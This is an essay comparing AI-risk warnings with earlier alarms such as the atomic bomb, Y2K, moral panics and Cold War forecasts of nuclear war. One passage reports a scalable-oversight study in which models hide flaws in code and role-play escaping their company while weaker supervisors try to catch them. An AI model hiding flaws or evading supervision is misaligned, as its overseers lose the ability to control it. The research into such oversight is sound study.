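# Historical analogies for AI risk: nuclear weapons, computer scares and Y2K

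## How fears of AI are compared with earlier fears

Historical analogies for AI risk compare present warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) with earlier warnings about other technologies. The usual comparisons are with the atomic bomb, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, the spread of automation after 1945, personal computers, and the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates that many people expected to cause failures on 1 January 2000. Some writers cite these episodes to reassure people about AI, and others to alarm them.

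Fears about advanced AI vary widely in severity. People may misuse it to attack computer networks or design weapons. It may cause accidents when someone trusts it with work it does badly. A very capable system may pursue goals its makers never intended and resist correction, so that humans lose control of it. At the extreme, some researchers fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning on different sides of the dispute, records the argument that a failure of AI safety might be irreversible, which is one reason the larger fears weigh so heavily with those who hold them.

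### Two opposite inferences

Some people find reassurance in the argument that people feared new technology before and were wrong. James A. Lewis makes this argument bluntly in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He calls the fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved mistaken. In 1964 the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, but obesity spread instead. In the early 1970s writers thought the Earth could not sustain four billion people, and it now holds eight billion. The fear that machines will abolish work goes back to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed looms in the early nineteenth century.

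*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) begins the list much earlier, with Socrates' warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make people forgetful. Its conclusion is more careful than Lewis's. The paper gives some weight to the long run of mistaken alarms, but argues that they don't prove the present one mistaken, because earlier tools stored or transmitted the results of thinking, while AI agents can replace a step of the thinking itself.

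The opposite inference is that people escaped a danger because they took it seriously. Lewis's own essay gives an example: he exempts nuclear weapons from his list of imaginary catastrophes, calls them the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe, and credits the dismantling of arsenals with reducing the risk. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) finds some of the same pattern in milder cases: writing, printing, industry and the internet were all disruptive, and became governable as new norms, standards and institutions emerged. Even in this more comforting history, people had to work to build those institutions.

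Lewis's list shows that the famine did not occur on the scale forecast but does not explain why, and the two inferences differ on the reason.

### What can become of a warning

A warning can end in five ways.

1. It proves a false alarm: the danger was never there, or was far smaller than the warning claimed. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, and the epidemic never came, as Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.
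2. People avert a real danger by acting on the warning. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol against chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization), the layer should return to its 1980 state if present policies hold.
3. People escape a real danger by luck. In 1971 a crop disease called southern corn leaf blight came back to American fields, as officials had predicted, but did much less damage than the year before, probably because the weather changed.
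4. The danger comes true. Scientists raised concerns in the 1980s that acid rain might harm forests, and in 1996 a US federal assessment reported damage to high-altitude spruce and fir in the east.
5. Nobody can tell yet. Hansen and Tickner put the long-term health effects of mobile phones here when they wrote in 2013, and the warnings of an AI catastrophe belong here now.

False alarms, averted dangers and lucky escapes look alike afterwards, because in each case no disaster happened. Some definitions even merge them. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note for people who issue disaster warnings, defines a false alarm as an event that does not occur when someone has issued a warning. By that definition, a warning would count as a false alarm even if it led people to prevent the disaster. Telling the three apart requires knowing what would have happened if people had acted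 differently, which nobody can observe directly.

The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention makes a warning look needless afterwards, because no disaster occurred. The standard example, though a disputed one, is the Y2K bug, which programmers spent years repairing before little went wrong. *Why They Disagree* describes a related argument from AI pessimists, that the absence of past catastrophe breeds complacency.

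The paradox is also convenient, because anyone whose prediction fails can say that the prediction prevented the harm. That claim needs its own evidence, which is sometimes available. The swine flu programme had vaccinated only about 40 million of some 200 million Americans when officials suspended it in December 1976, and the virus reappeared nowhere in the world that winter. American vaccinations can hardly explain its absence from places the programme never reached, so "false alarm" seems a safe verdict. WMO (2025) attributed the low ozone loss of 2024 partly to natural causes, so one good year is weak evidence that the ozone treaty works, and the long-term trend matters more.

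The corn blight shows how easily a case can be misclassified. Hansen and Tickner count it as a false alarm, but it was closer to a lucky escape. By their own account, officials were right that the disease would return, and the weather probably saved the crop.

### False alarms from sensible people

A warning can be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm. *The boy who cried wolf*, by Roulston and Smith, shows this using the shepherd boy of the fable. Let *p* be the probability that a wolf is there, *L* the loss if it attacks an undefended flock, and *C* the cost of calling the villagers out. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and crying wolf costs *C*, so the boy should cry wolf whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If six villagers each lose an hour worth $10, *C* is $60. If the wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, *L* is $600. The boy should therefore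 shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, even though up to nine in ten of his warnings could be false.

The same calculation roughly applies to swine flu. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for vaccination. The influenza pandemic of 1957 had cost about $7 billion and some 70,000 lives. A 2 percent chance of a similar pandemic would have justified the expense on financial grounds alone, assuming that vaccination would have prevented the whole loss.

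But the calculation is incomplete. By mid-December 1976, health officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among the vaccinated. Over 4,100 lawsuits followed. Hansen and Tickner still think it is far from obvious that the decision was an overreaction given what scientists knew, though they note that the responsible committee never properly discussed making the vaccine and holding it in reserve. The boy's arithmetic also holds only if the villagers keep coming. For AI, *C* is also disputed. Lewis argues that rules based on exaggerated fear would stifle economies and hurt poorer people most.

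### Moral panics and technopanics

"False alarm" is a judgement about a danger. "Moral panic" is a judgement about a reaction, and the two can come apart.

A moral panic is a surge of public alarm out of proportion to the harm, often directed at a group or habit that people see as a threat to society. The British sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the outcry over two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. In his definition, which Garland (2008) quotes at length in *On the concept of moral panic*, a condition, an episode or a group of people comes to be seen as "a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media portray it in stereotypes. Editors, bishops and politicians take up the cause, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The condition then fades from view or gets worse.

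Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned this into five criteria in 1994:

- concern: some conduct or event makes people anxious;
- hostility: people cast those responsible as "folk devils", Cohen's word for the villains of a panic;
- consensus: the negative reaction is broad and unified;
- disproportion: people exaggerate the extent of the conduct or the threat it poses;
- volatility: the alarm erupts suddenly and may vanish as fast.

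Garland thinks the list omits something essential, which is that the alarmed see the offending conduct as a symptom of a wider moral decline.

Calling a fear a moral panic depends mainly on showing that it is out of proportion to the harm, and critics say that nobody can measure this. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, replies by comparing one harm with another. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD the greatest threat facing the country, more dangerous than the Vietnam War, while alcohol, which also causes delusions and injuries, drew far less outrage. Goode adds that something can be harmful even if the fear of it is disproportionate. His method works tolerably well for harms that have already happened and can be counted, but much less well for a catastrophe that would happen once or not at all. Garland concedes that disputes over proportion become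 hard to settle when they concern the size of a potential threat.

The label "moral panic" also comes from outsiders, who have their own reasons to doubt the alarm. Garland describes how Philip Jenkins, a scholar of moral panics, set out to debunk the alarm over child pornography on the internet but concluded that the problem was real and neglected. Cohen himself later wrote about the opposite failure, denial, in which a society stays silent about something that should disturb it.

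It is also unclear whether the concept of moral panic fits physical dangers. Critcher's *Moral Panic Analysis* (2008) lists the fields where scholars have mainly applied it, including drugs, immigration, street crime and media violence, which are mostly matters of human conduct. Garland separates moral panics from fears of material hazards such as nuclear disaster or global warming, though he warns against drawing the line too sharply. Goode finds it hard to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) observes that many of the leading figures warning of catastrophe run or fund the companies that build AI, which may be another reason AI fits the concept awkwardly.

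A technopanic is a moral panic about a new technology or its users. Marwick, in *To Catch a Predator?*, applied the word to the alarm over internet pornography in 1996 and the later alarm over sexual predators on the social network MySpace. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, quotes her list of a technopanic's three features: a focus on new media, a tendency to treat young people's use of them as a sickness, and an attempt to regulate the young or the companies that serve them. These features fit the scares over home computers far better than the fear of the atomic bomb. Marwick grants that both of her panics grew from legitimate concerns, but measuring the harm is not her main purpose, so calling something a technopanic in her sense doesn't settle how much danger there was.

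People can also worry about the wrong risks. In *They Built What?!*, Magid (2024) looks back on four decades of writing about technology and admits that his 1994 guide to children's online safety focused on risks that turned out to be rare. None of his early work mentioned cyberbullying.

### Reference classes and base rates

Anyone who argues from past scares to AI is using a reference class, the set of past cases to which a new case is compared. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class. If seven in ten earlier warnings of a certain kind proved false, someone who knew nothing else about the next one would start by giving it a 70 percent chance of being false. Choosing the class is harder than calculating the rate, and the result varies widely depending on the class chosen.

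Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined 31 public warnings about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, old enough for scientists to have changed their minds about many of them. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book of the same name, reports that 18 were valid and 13 were not, a base rate of 58 percent for true warnings. That figure is rough because Mazur took the cases from an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, who had picked his from more than 200 episodes without closely following any rule.

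Hansen and Tickner looked instead for false alarms, examining 88 cases that others had cited as needless regulation. Only four passed their test, which required that a government had regulated and that later science had shown with high confidence that the suspected risk was absent. This strict test somewhat favors people who warn of risks, because it excludes false alarms that never led to regulation. The scare linking the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine to autism does not count, for example, because no government restricted the vaccine, although large studies found no link. Still, about a third of the 88 cases were real risks, which is striking for a list of supposed false alarms, and another third were still undecided.

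*False alarms and close calls* reports that no tornado was verified for about three in four American tornado warnings in 2003. It also argues that the official measure misstates how many warnings were truly false.

Someone who groups AI with writing and the pocket calculator will expect another false alarm, while someone who groups it with drugs and pesticides will think the warning is more likely to be right than wrong. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which Lewis regards as unique, gives no useful base rate because there is only one case.

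### The questions to put to each case

Counting cases is therefore a poor substitute for examining them, and the same questions apply to each one. The first is who gave the warning and on what grounds. Mazur found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions proved true more often than warnings from government officials or campaigners, while the amount of publicity was unrelated to whether a warning was true. The second is what people did about the warning, and whether they did enough, soon enough, to have made a difference. The third is what happened, including in places where nobody acted, and the fourth is what would have happened if people had responded differently.

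## Warnings about the atomic bomb before it existed

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for London, read about the speech in a newspaper. Szilard later recalled that it irritated him and that, while crossing a street, he realized a nuclear chain reaction might prove Rutherford wrong. Twelve years later the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with bombs that used such a reaction.

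Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, concludes that a flat dismissal by prominent experts is much weaker evidence than it seems. However, the story of Rutherford and Szilard is a single case, remembered because the dismissal proved wrong, so it shows little about how often such dismissals are right. Some details are also uncertain. Szilard may have had his idea a few days later than is usually claimed, and Rutherford may have had private doubts, since he reportedly warned a British minister that nuclear energy might one day matter in war.

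### The chain reaction

Szilard's idea of a chain reaction depended on the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered only the year before. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so the nucleus of an atom does not repel them and they can get inside.

1. A neutron enters a nucleus and splits it, which releases energy and two or more new neutrons.
2. Each new neutron enters another nucleus and splits that.
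3. If two neutrons from every split go on to cause another, the number of splits doubles each round: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

After 80 doublings, the number of neutrons in a chain reaction is about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb this takes about a millionth of a second. The lump of material has to be large enough to sustain the reaction, because in a small one too many neutrons escape through the surface.

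In 1933 Szilard knew of no element that behaved this way. The patent he applied for in 1934 relied partly on clusters of two or four neutrons, for which there was no good evidence, and it did not describe a workable bomb or reactor. Someone who read it in 1935 could reasonably have thought him a crank.

In December 1938, Otto Hahn in Berlin supplied the missing fact by discovering fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons. Until then, according to Ord, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction. After the news spread, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility within about a week of each other. Szilard's early start gave him almost no technical lead, but he had spent five years thinking about what a chain reaction would mean in a war with Germany.

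### Secrecy among physicists

Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if people may die of it. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of human extinction from AI, retells the exchange to show that even a great expert's intuition is a poor guide to drastic change.

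Fermi's estimate of a 10 percent chance of a nuclear chain reaction was reasonable, since nobody had yet measured how many neutrons fission releases. His mistake was to treat 10 percent as a reason for carrying on as usual. Szilard later recalled that both men thought of themselves as conservative. Fermi took that to mean playing down an unproven possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the possibility was real and taking precautions. Ord reports the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety, where AI researchers thought it conservative to assume that progress would be no faster than expected, and safety specialists thought it conservative to assume that progress would be faster.

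In March 1939 Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller, another Hungarian émigré, met to decide whether to publish. Fermi wanted to publish, but he was outvoted two to one and accepted the decision. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris did not accept it and published in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April. The second paper showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a weapons project followed at once.

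Ord treats this as an example of the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, even if the rest think the action is harmful. He mentions voting as a remedy, which worked in New York but did not bind anyone in Paris.

Szilard had more success keeping later discoveries secret. He persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite works well in a reactor, and Louis Turner to hold back a paper on what became the plutonium bomb. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and depended instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Ord's own account gives reasons to doubt how much the secrecy mattered. Soviet physicists published the correct result for graphite in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. The Germans also worked out the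 use of plutonium for themselves, two months after Turner wrote to Szilard.

Soviet scientists guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known names had disappeared from the journals. The general idea was never hidden. In *Death dust, 1941*, Wellerstein (2014) says that one of the biggest misconceptions about the bomb project is that all knowledge of fission was secret before Hiroshima.

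### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilard's best-known warning is a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, that he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign. It explained that a chain reaction might make a new kind of bomb possible and, according to the Nuclear Museum, asked the government to support a large experiment. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

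The causal link is weaker than that suggests. Roosevelt set up a committee, which spent about $15 million in three years. The programme spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three, and Ord attributes the increase largely to British research. In 1941 a British report concluded that a bomb was feasible, but the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results. Lawrence then pressed the case in Washington.

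Katja Grace reached a similar conclusion in a 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. People had cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk, and MIRI wanted to know whether he had. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Grace found his predictions were good. He correctly expected that a chain reaction was possible, that it could make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such a bomb could matter in the war with Germany.

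His actions achieved less. The 1934 patent neither hid the idea nor brought it to the army's attention, and it is unclear which he intended. His campaign for secrecy probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that project fell far behind for other reasons. The letter alerted Roosevelt, but the resulting committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration. These findings count against the hope that early warning is enough, and they are more credible because they come from an organisation that exists largely to give early warnings.

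Szilard correctly predicted that an atomic bomb was possible, but his prediction of a German bomb did not come true. Germany never came close to building one, because its officials gave the work low priority in 1942 and the Nazis had driven out many of the scientists who could have built it. Ord considers the threat serious even in hindsight, since Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, and it helped lead to the American one. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail.

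### The Franck Report

In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, sent the War Department a report on the political consequences of the bomb. The Franck Report argued that secrecy could not protect the American lead for more than a few years because the basic science was widely known. It also argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement and start an arms race. The committee proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island.

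That same month a panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, reluctantly concluded that a demonstration of the bomb was unlikely to end the war. In July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had seen the surrender terms and had a chance to accept them, but it never reached him. According to the Nuclear Museum, the petition spread quickly at the Oak Ridge site until the military stopped it as a security risk.

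The forecast of an arms race was accurate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the one formal attempt at international control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. It is much less certain that a demonstration of the bomb would have prevented the arms race, because Soviet spies had been reporting on the project for years and Stalin had his own reasons for wanting a bomb.

### What Ord concludes from the spying

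Soviet spies collected about 10,000 pages on the British and American work. The most valuable source was probably Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory who passed on detailed plans of the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

Ord argues that AI safety research has to proceed alongside the development of more powerful systems. Some people have suggested building those systems first and working on safety just before they reach general, human-level intelligence. That plan requires a lead over competitors long enough to pause and do the safety work. Key ideas leaked from wartime laboratories under military guard between two months and two years after each breakthrough, and a company in peacetime would be unlikely to keep its ideas secret for longer.

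He concedes that the Soviets had unusual advantages, above all sympathisers who spied out of conviction and disliked being paid. Even with this help, stolen ideas did not wipe out the American lead. By his own dates, the Soviets tested a bomb four years after the Americans, because they still needed uranium, reactors and factories. How reassuring this is about AI depends on whether a rival needs computing equipment as well as ideas, and on whether thieves can copy a finished system outright, which nobody could do with a bomb.

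*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It contrasts Ord's view of secrecy with that of Zaidi and Dafoe, who think secrecy also damages an organisation's own deliberation and the trust that cooperation requires.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere, a danger that did not depend on war. The explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth, and light nuclei would collide hard enough to fuse, which releases more energy. If nitrogen nuclei in the air fused, they might heat the air around them until it fused too, and the reaction could spread around the planet.

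Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's later recollection that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. Further calculations soon persuaded the group, including Teller, that it could not happen.

The best-known version of the argument is a Los Alamos report numbered LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the first test. The wartime reasoning was probably similar. The report compares two rates in a region of very hot air:

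- **Energy gained.** This depends on how many nuclei there are, how fast they move, how readily they fuse when they collide, and how much energy each fusion releases.
- **Energy lost.** Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, and the electrons give it off as radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so it escapes without heating the surroundings.

The safety factor is the energy lost divided by the energy gained. Above 1, the reaction loses energy faster than it gains it, so it cools and goes out.

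Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed a near-worst case, that nuclei fused whenever they touched. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. But the ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times the temperature inside an exploding fission bomb.

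Reaching that temperature was a separate obstacle. A bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, or the fusion energy would escape. That would require fissioning about 1,500 tonnes of material completely, even if all the energy went into the air, and the report estimated that at most 1 percent would. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, of which less than one kilogram fissioned. A larger fireball would not help, because radiation crossing it would take even more energy from the electrons on its way out, through an effect Compton had discovered two decades earlier.

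The safety factor of 1.6 was calculated from deliberately exaggerated dangers, so the real margin was much larger. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" still mentioned a distant chance that the air might burn in some less simple way, and called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, settled the question. They found that igniting even the oceans would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains.

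Ord accepts the answer but criticises how the scientists reached it. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people checking the sums wanted the bomb to work. He also points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954. The Los Alamos physicists had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. That form contributed more than the one they were counting on, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted. If experts could make that mistake after years of work, the chance of an error in the 1942 calculation was not negligible, however small a danger the scientists had calculated. Ord suggests that a second team should have worked on the problem independently, and a "red team" should have argued for stopping.

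### Three in a million

The number that popular accounts often attach to this episode comes from a 1959 article in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview with Compton. According to Buck, he would have halted the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower.

The figure varies between retellings. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives the limit as 3 × 10⁻⁵, or thirty in a million. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives one in three million, which is ninety times lower.

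LA-602 doesn't contain such a probability either. It gives a ratio of energies, and turning that into odds would require an estimate of how likely the physics or the arithmetic was to be wrong. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, always denied that there had been a real chance of disaster. In a 1991 interview, which undefined314 quotes on Physics Forums, he said Konopinski had shown it to be "incredibly impossible". Teller was slightly less categorical. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because at that time the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. "Three in a million" is best read as Compton's recollection, as reported by a novelist, of how much risk he would have tolerated.

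### A "Compton constant" for AI

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI safety campaigner, wants AI companies to make a comparable calculation before they build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at everything. They would calculate the probability that humans lose control of such a system, which Engels and colleagues, including Tegmark, call the Compton constant. The Guardian reports that Tegmark put the chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90 percent. He argues that if several companies calculated the Compton constant and agreed on it, governments would find the political will for common safety rules.

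In the paper, researchers try to show how one might begin. They had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in four games. In one, a model hides a flaw in a computer program and another looks for it. In another, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a company while a second model tries to stop it. The researchers rated each model's skill on the Elo scale used in chess, then calculated how well a chain of supervisors would do if each model, once trusted, oversaw a slightly stronger one.

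In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent would expect to win about one game in eleven. With the same gap in general ability, supervision succeeded 9.4 percent of the time in the escape game, 10.0 percent with the hidden flaws and 13.5 percent in Mafia, a party game of deception. In the fourth game, where a judge decided which of two debating models was right, it succeeded 51.7 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

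The supervisors did poorly, but these results are far from establishing how likely a real AI is to escape. The models were instructed to misbehave, and in the escape game another language model decided who had won. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out, and they present the work as a first step, to be repeated in more realistic settings.

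A deeper objection is that the 1946 calculation rested on well-tested physics. The physicists did not know how readily nitrogen fuses, but they could set an upper limit and show that even then the atmosphere would not ignite. AI researchers have no comparable limit on how well a future system might deceive its supervisors, so they have to extrapolate from weaker systems. Unlike nitrogen, an AI system might also try to defeat the people studying it. AI experts also disagree far more than Teller's colleagues, who converged once they had done the calculations. In the estimates that Engels and colleagues list, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, considers the risk of losing control negligible; Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, puts it at 10 to 20 percent; and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, considers loss of control the most likely outcome.

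A company that calculated its own Compton constant would have a motive to find a low number, as Ord thinks the wartime physicists did. Still, regulators of other dangerous technologies use numerical limits. The United States expects a nuclear reactor to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, and builders have to show their reasoning.

A single number may not be enough, because the gamble may be repeated. If *p* is the chance of losing control on each occasion, the chance of keeping it through *n* occasions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls below one half by the seventh occasion if *p* is 10 percent, and after about 231,000 occasions if *p* is three in a million.

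The closest equivalent to LA-602 in AI is a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Researchers have outlined a safety case for systems that might be working against their developers, based on monitoring the systems and restricting what they can do. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), nobody has yet demonstrated one.

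## Forecasts of nuclear war that have not come true

The belief that the next war would end civilisation is older than the atomic bomb. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. The full speech, reproduced by Airminded (2007), a blog on the history of air power, is less hopeless than its famous lines, because Baldwin wanted the air powers to consider abolishing their air forces if they could find a way to stop anyone turning airliners into bombers.

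British officials estimated the casualties they feared from German bombing. *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of wartime social policy, traces their estimates to the raids of 1917–18, from which the Air Staff derived a rate of fifty casualties per ton of bombs. Officials multiplied that rate by ever larger estimates of the tonnage Germany could drop, and by 1937 most of those in the civil departments no longer knew where the rate came from. One calculation assumed sixty days of bombing and produced an estimate of 600,000 deaths. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

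Enemy attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole war. According to *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of the same history, a ton of bombs on a large city caused fifteen to twenty casualties. Titmuss thinks shelters and evacuation may explain part of the difference from the forecasts, and blames much of the rest on inadequate research and an overestimate of German air power. The planners also overlooked homelessness, and by June 1941 bombing had left some 2.25 million people without homes.

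Aircraft destroyed cities in the Second World War, as predicted, but civilisation did not collapse. The war killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, which Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* compares to the toll of the Thirty Years' War, fought with pikes and muskets. The people who had predicted doom felt vindicated anyway, and they now had the much more powerful atomic bomb to worry about.

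### What the forecasters committed themselves to

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, has collected failed predictions of catastrophe for decades. *Quiet Cataclysm* (Mueller, 1995) has an appendix of them, and *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (Mueller, 2018) uses several to argue that people have exaggerated the nuclear danger since 1945. The best-known predictions differ considerably in what they claimed.

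| Forecaster | Forecast | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand Russell, philosopher, 1951 | By 2000, the end of human life, a return to barbarism, or a single world government | Unless something unforeseeable happened | None of the three |
| C. P. Snow, novelist and former scientist, 1960 | Some nuclear bombs go off within ten years | If there was no agreement on tests and the arms race sped up and spread | No bomb went off in war or by accident |
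| Herman Kahn, nuclear strategist, 1961 | A cataclysm before 2000, perhaps before 1965 | Unless people thought harder about strategy | No cataclysm |
| Hans Morgenthau, political scientist, 1979 | A strategic nuclear war | None: he believed nothing could prevent it | No war |
| Jonathan Schell, writer, 1982 | Humanity must soon choose between destroying itself and abolishing nuclear weapons | None | Neither |

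Mueller's 2018 article presents Snow as calling nuclear explosions a "certainty" but omits his condition. In his speech *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, Snow said disaster was certain if the powers did not accept limits on nuclear arms, beginning with a ban on tests. With those limits, the world would still run a finite risk. He reasoned statistically that once enough states had enough bombs, some would explode through "accident, or folly, or madness".

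In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all nuclear tests except those underground. That met part of Snow's condition for safety, though the arms race went on. China tested a bomb in 1964, within the six years Snow had allowed, but the "several other states" he expected to follow did not. His idea of how an accident might happen had some basis. In January 1966 an American bomber broke up over Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosive in two of its hydrogen bombs went off on impact, scattering plutonium without a nuclear explosion. Snow's mistake was to treat a risk that accumulates as a certainty within ten years, though he could not know how fast it accumulated.

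Morgenthau's forecast did worse. He thought the international system "too unstable to survive for long", but ten years later the Cold War was ending peacefully. Since he gave no date, his defenders could say that the war is still to come, but he left no room for anyone to prevent it, so they can't credit his warning with the peace. Schell's defenders have a slightly better case, because he wanted people to wake up to the danger and many did. But people never abolished nuclear weapons, which he thought they had to do to survive.

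### How frightened people were

Many Americans shared the forecasters' fear of war. In 1960, according to Gallup, 72 percent favoured a law requiring every community to build public bomb shelters. At the end of 1983, 52 percent put the chance of a world war within ten years at one half or higher, but by 1989 only 29 percent did. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, which reports the 1983 and 1989 figures, also found in surveys from 1990 that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving money. Gloomy people may save less for other reasons, but the finding is some evidence that respondents meant what they told pollsters.

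The share of American high-school seniors who said in a yearly survey that they often worried about nuclear war rose from under a tenth in the mid-1970s to roughly three in ten in 1982. According to Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis, the psychologists Diamond and Bachman used such answers to distinguish "nuclear concern", which meant worrying often about the risk, from "nuclear despair", which meant thinking annihilation likely and doubting that humanity would survive. In 1984 students at Brown University voted to ask the health service to stock suicide pills for survivors of a nuclear attack.

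These figures measure fear, which rises and falls with the news, so the near misses are better evidence of how great the danger was. Mueller's *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* analysed some 200 poll questions and found that expectations of war moved with the level of Cold War activity. The fear has also returned. In a survey taken after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 69 percent of American adults said they were extremely or somewhat concerned about nuclear war within five years, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

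### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers were hunting a Soviet diesel submarine, B-59, in the Atlantic north-east of Cuba. The Americans dropped hand grenades and practice depth charges to signal it to surface, not knowing that one of its torpedoes had a nuclear warhead. Washington had told Moscow what the signal meant, but the explanation apparently never reached the submarine. B-59's batteries were nearly flat, the heat inside was extreme and the crew had lost contact with Moscow.

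Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on B-59, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, took the explosions for an attack. Savitsky thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, happened to be aboard. By Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer, and brought the submarine to the surface.

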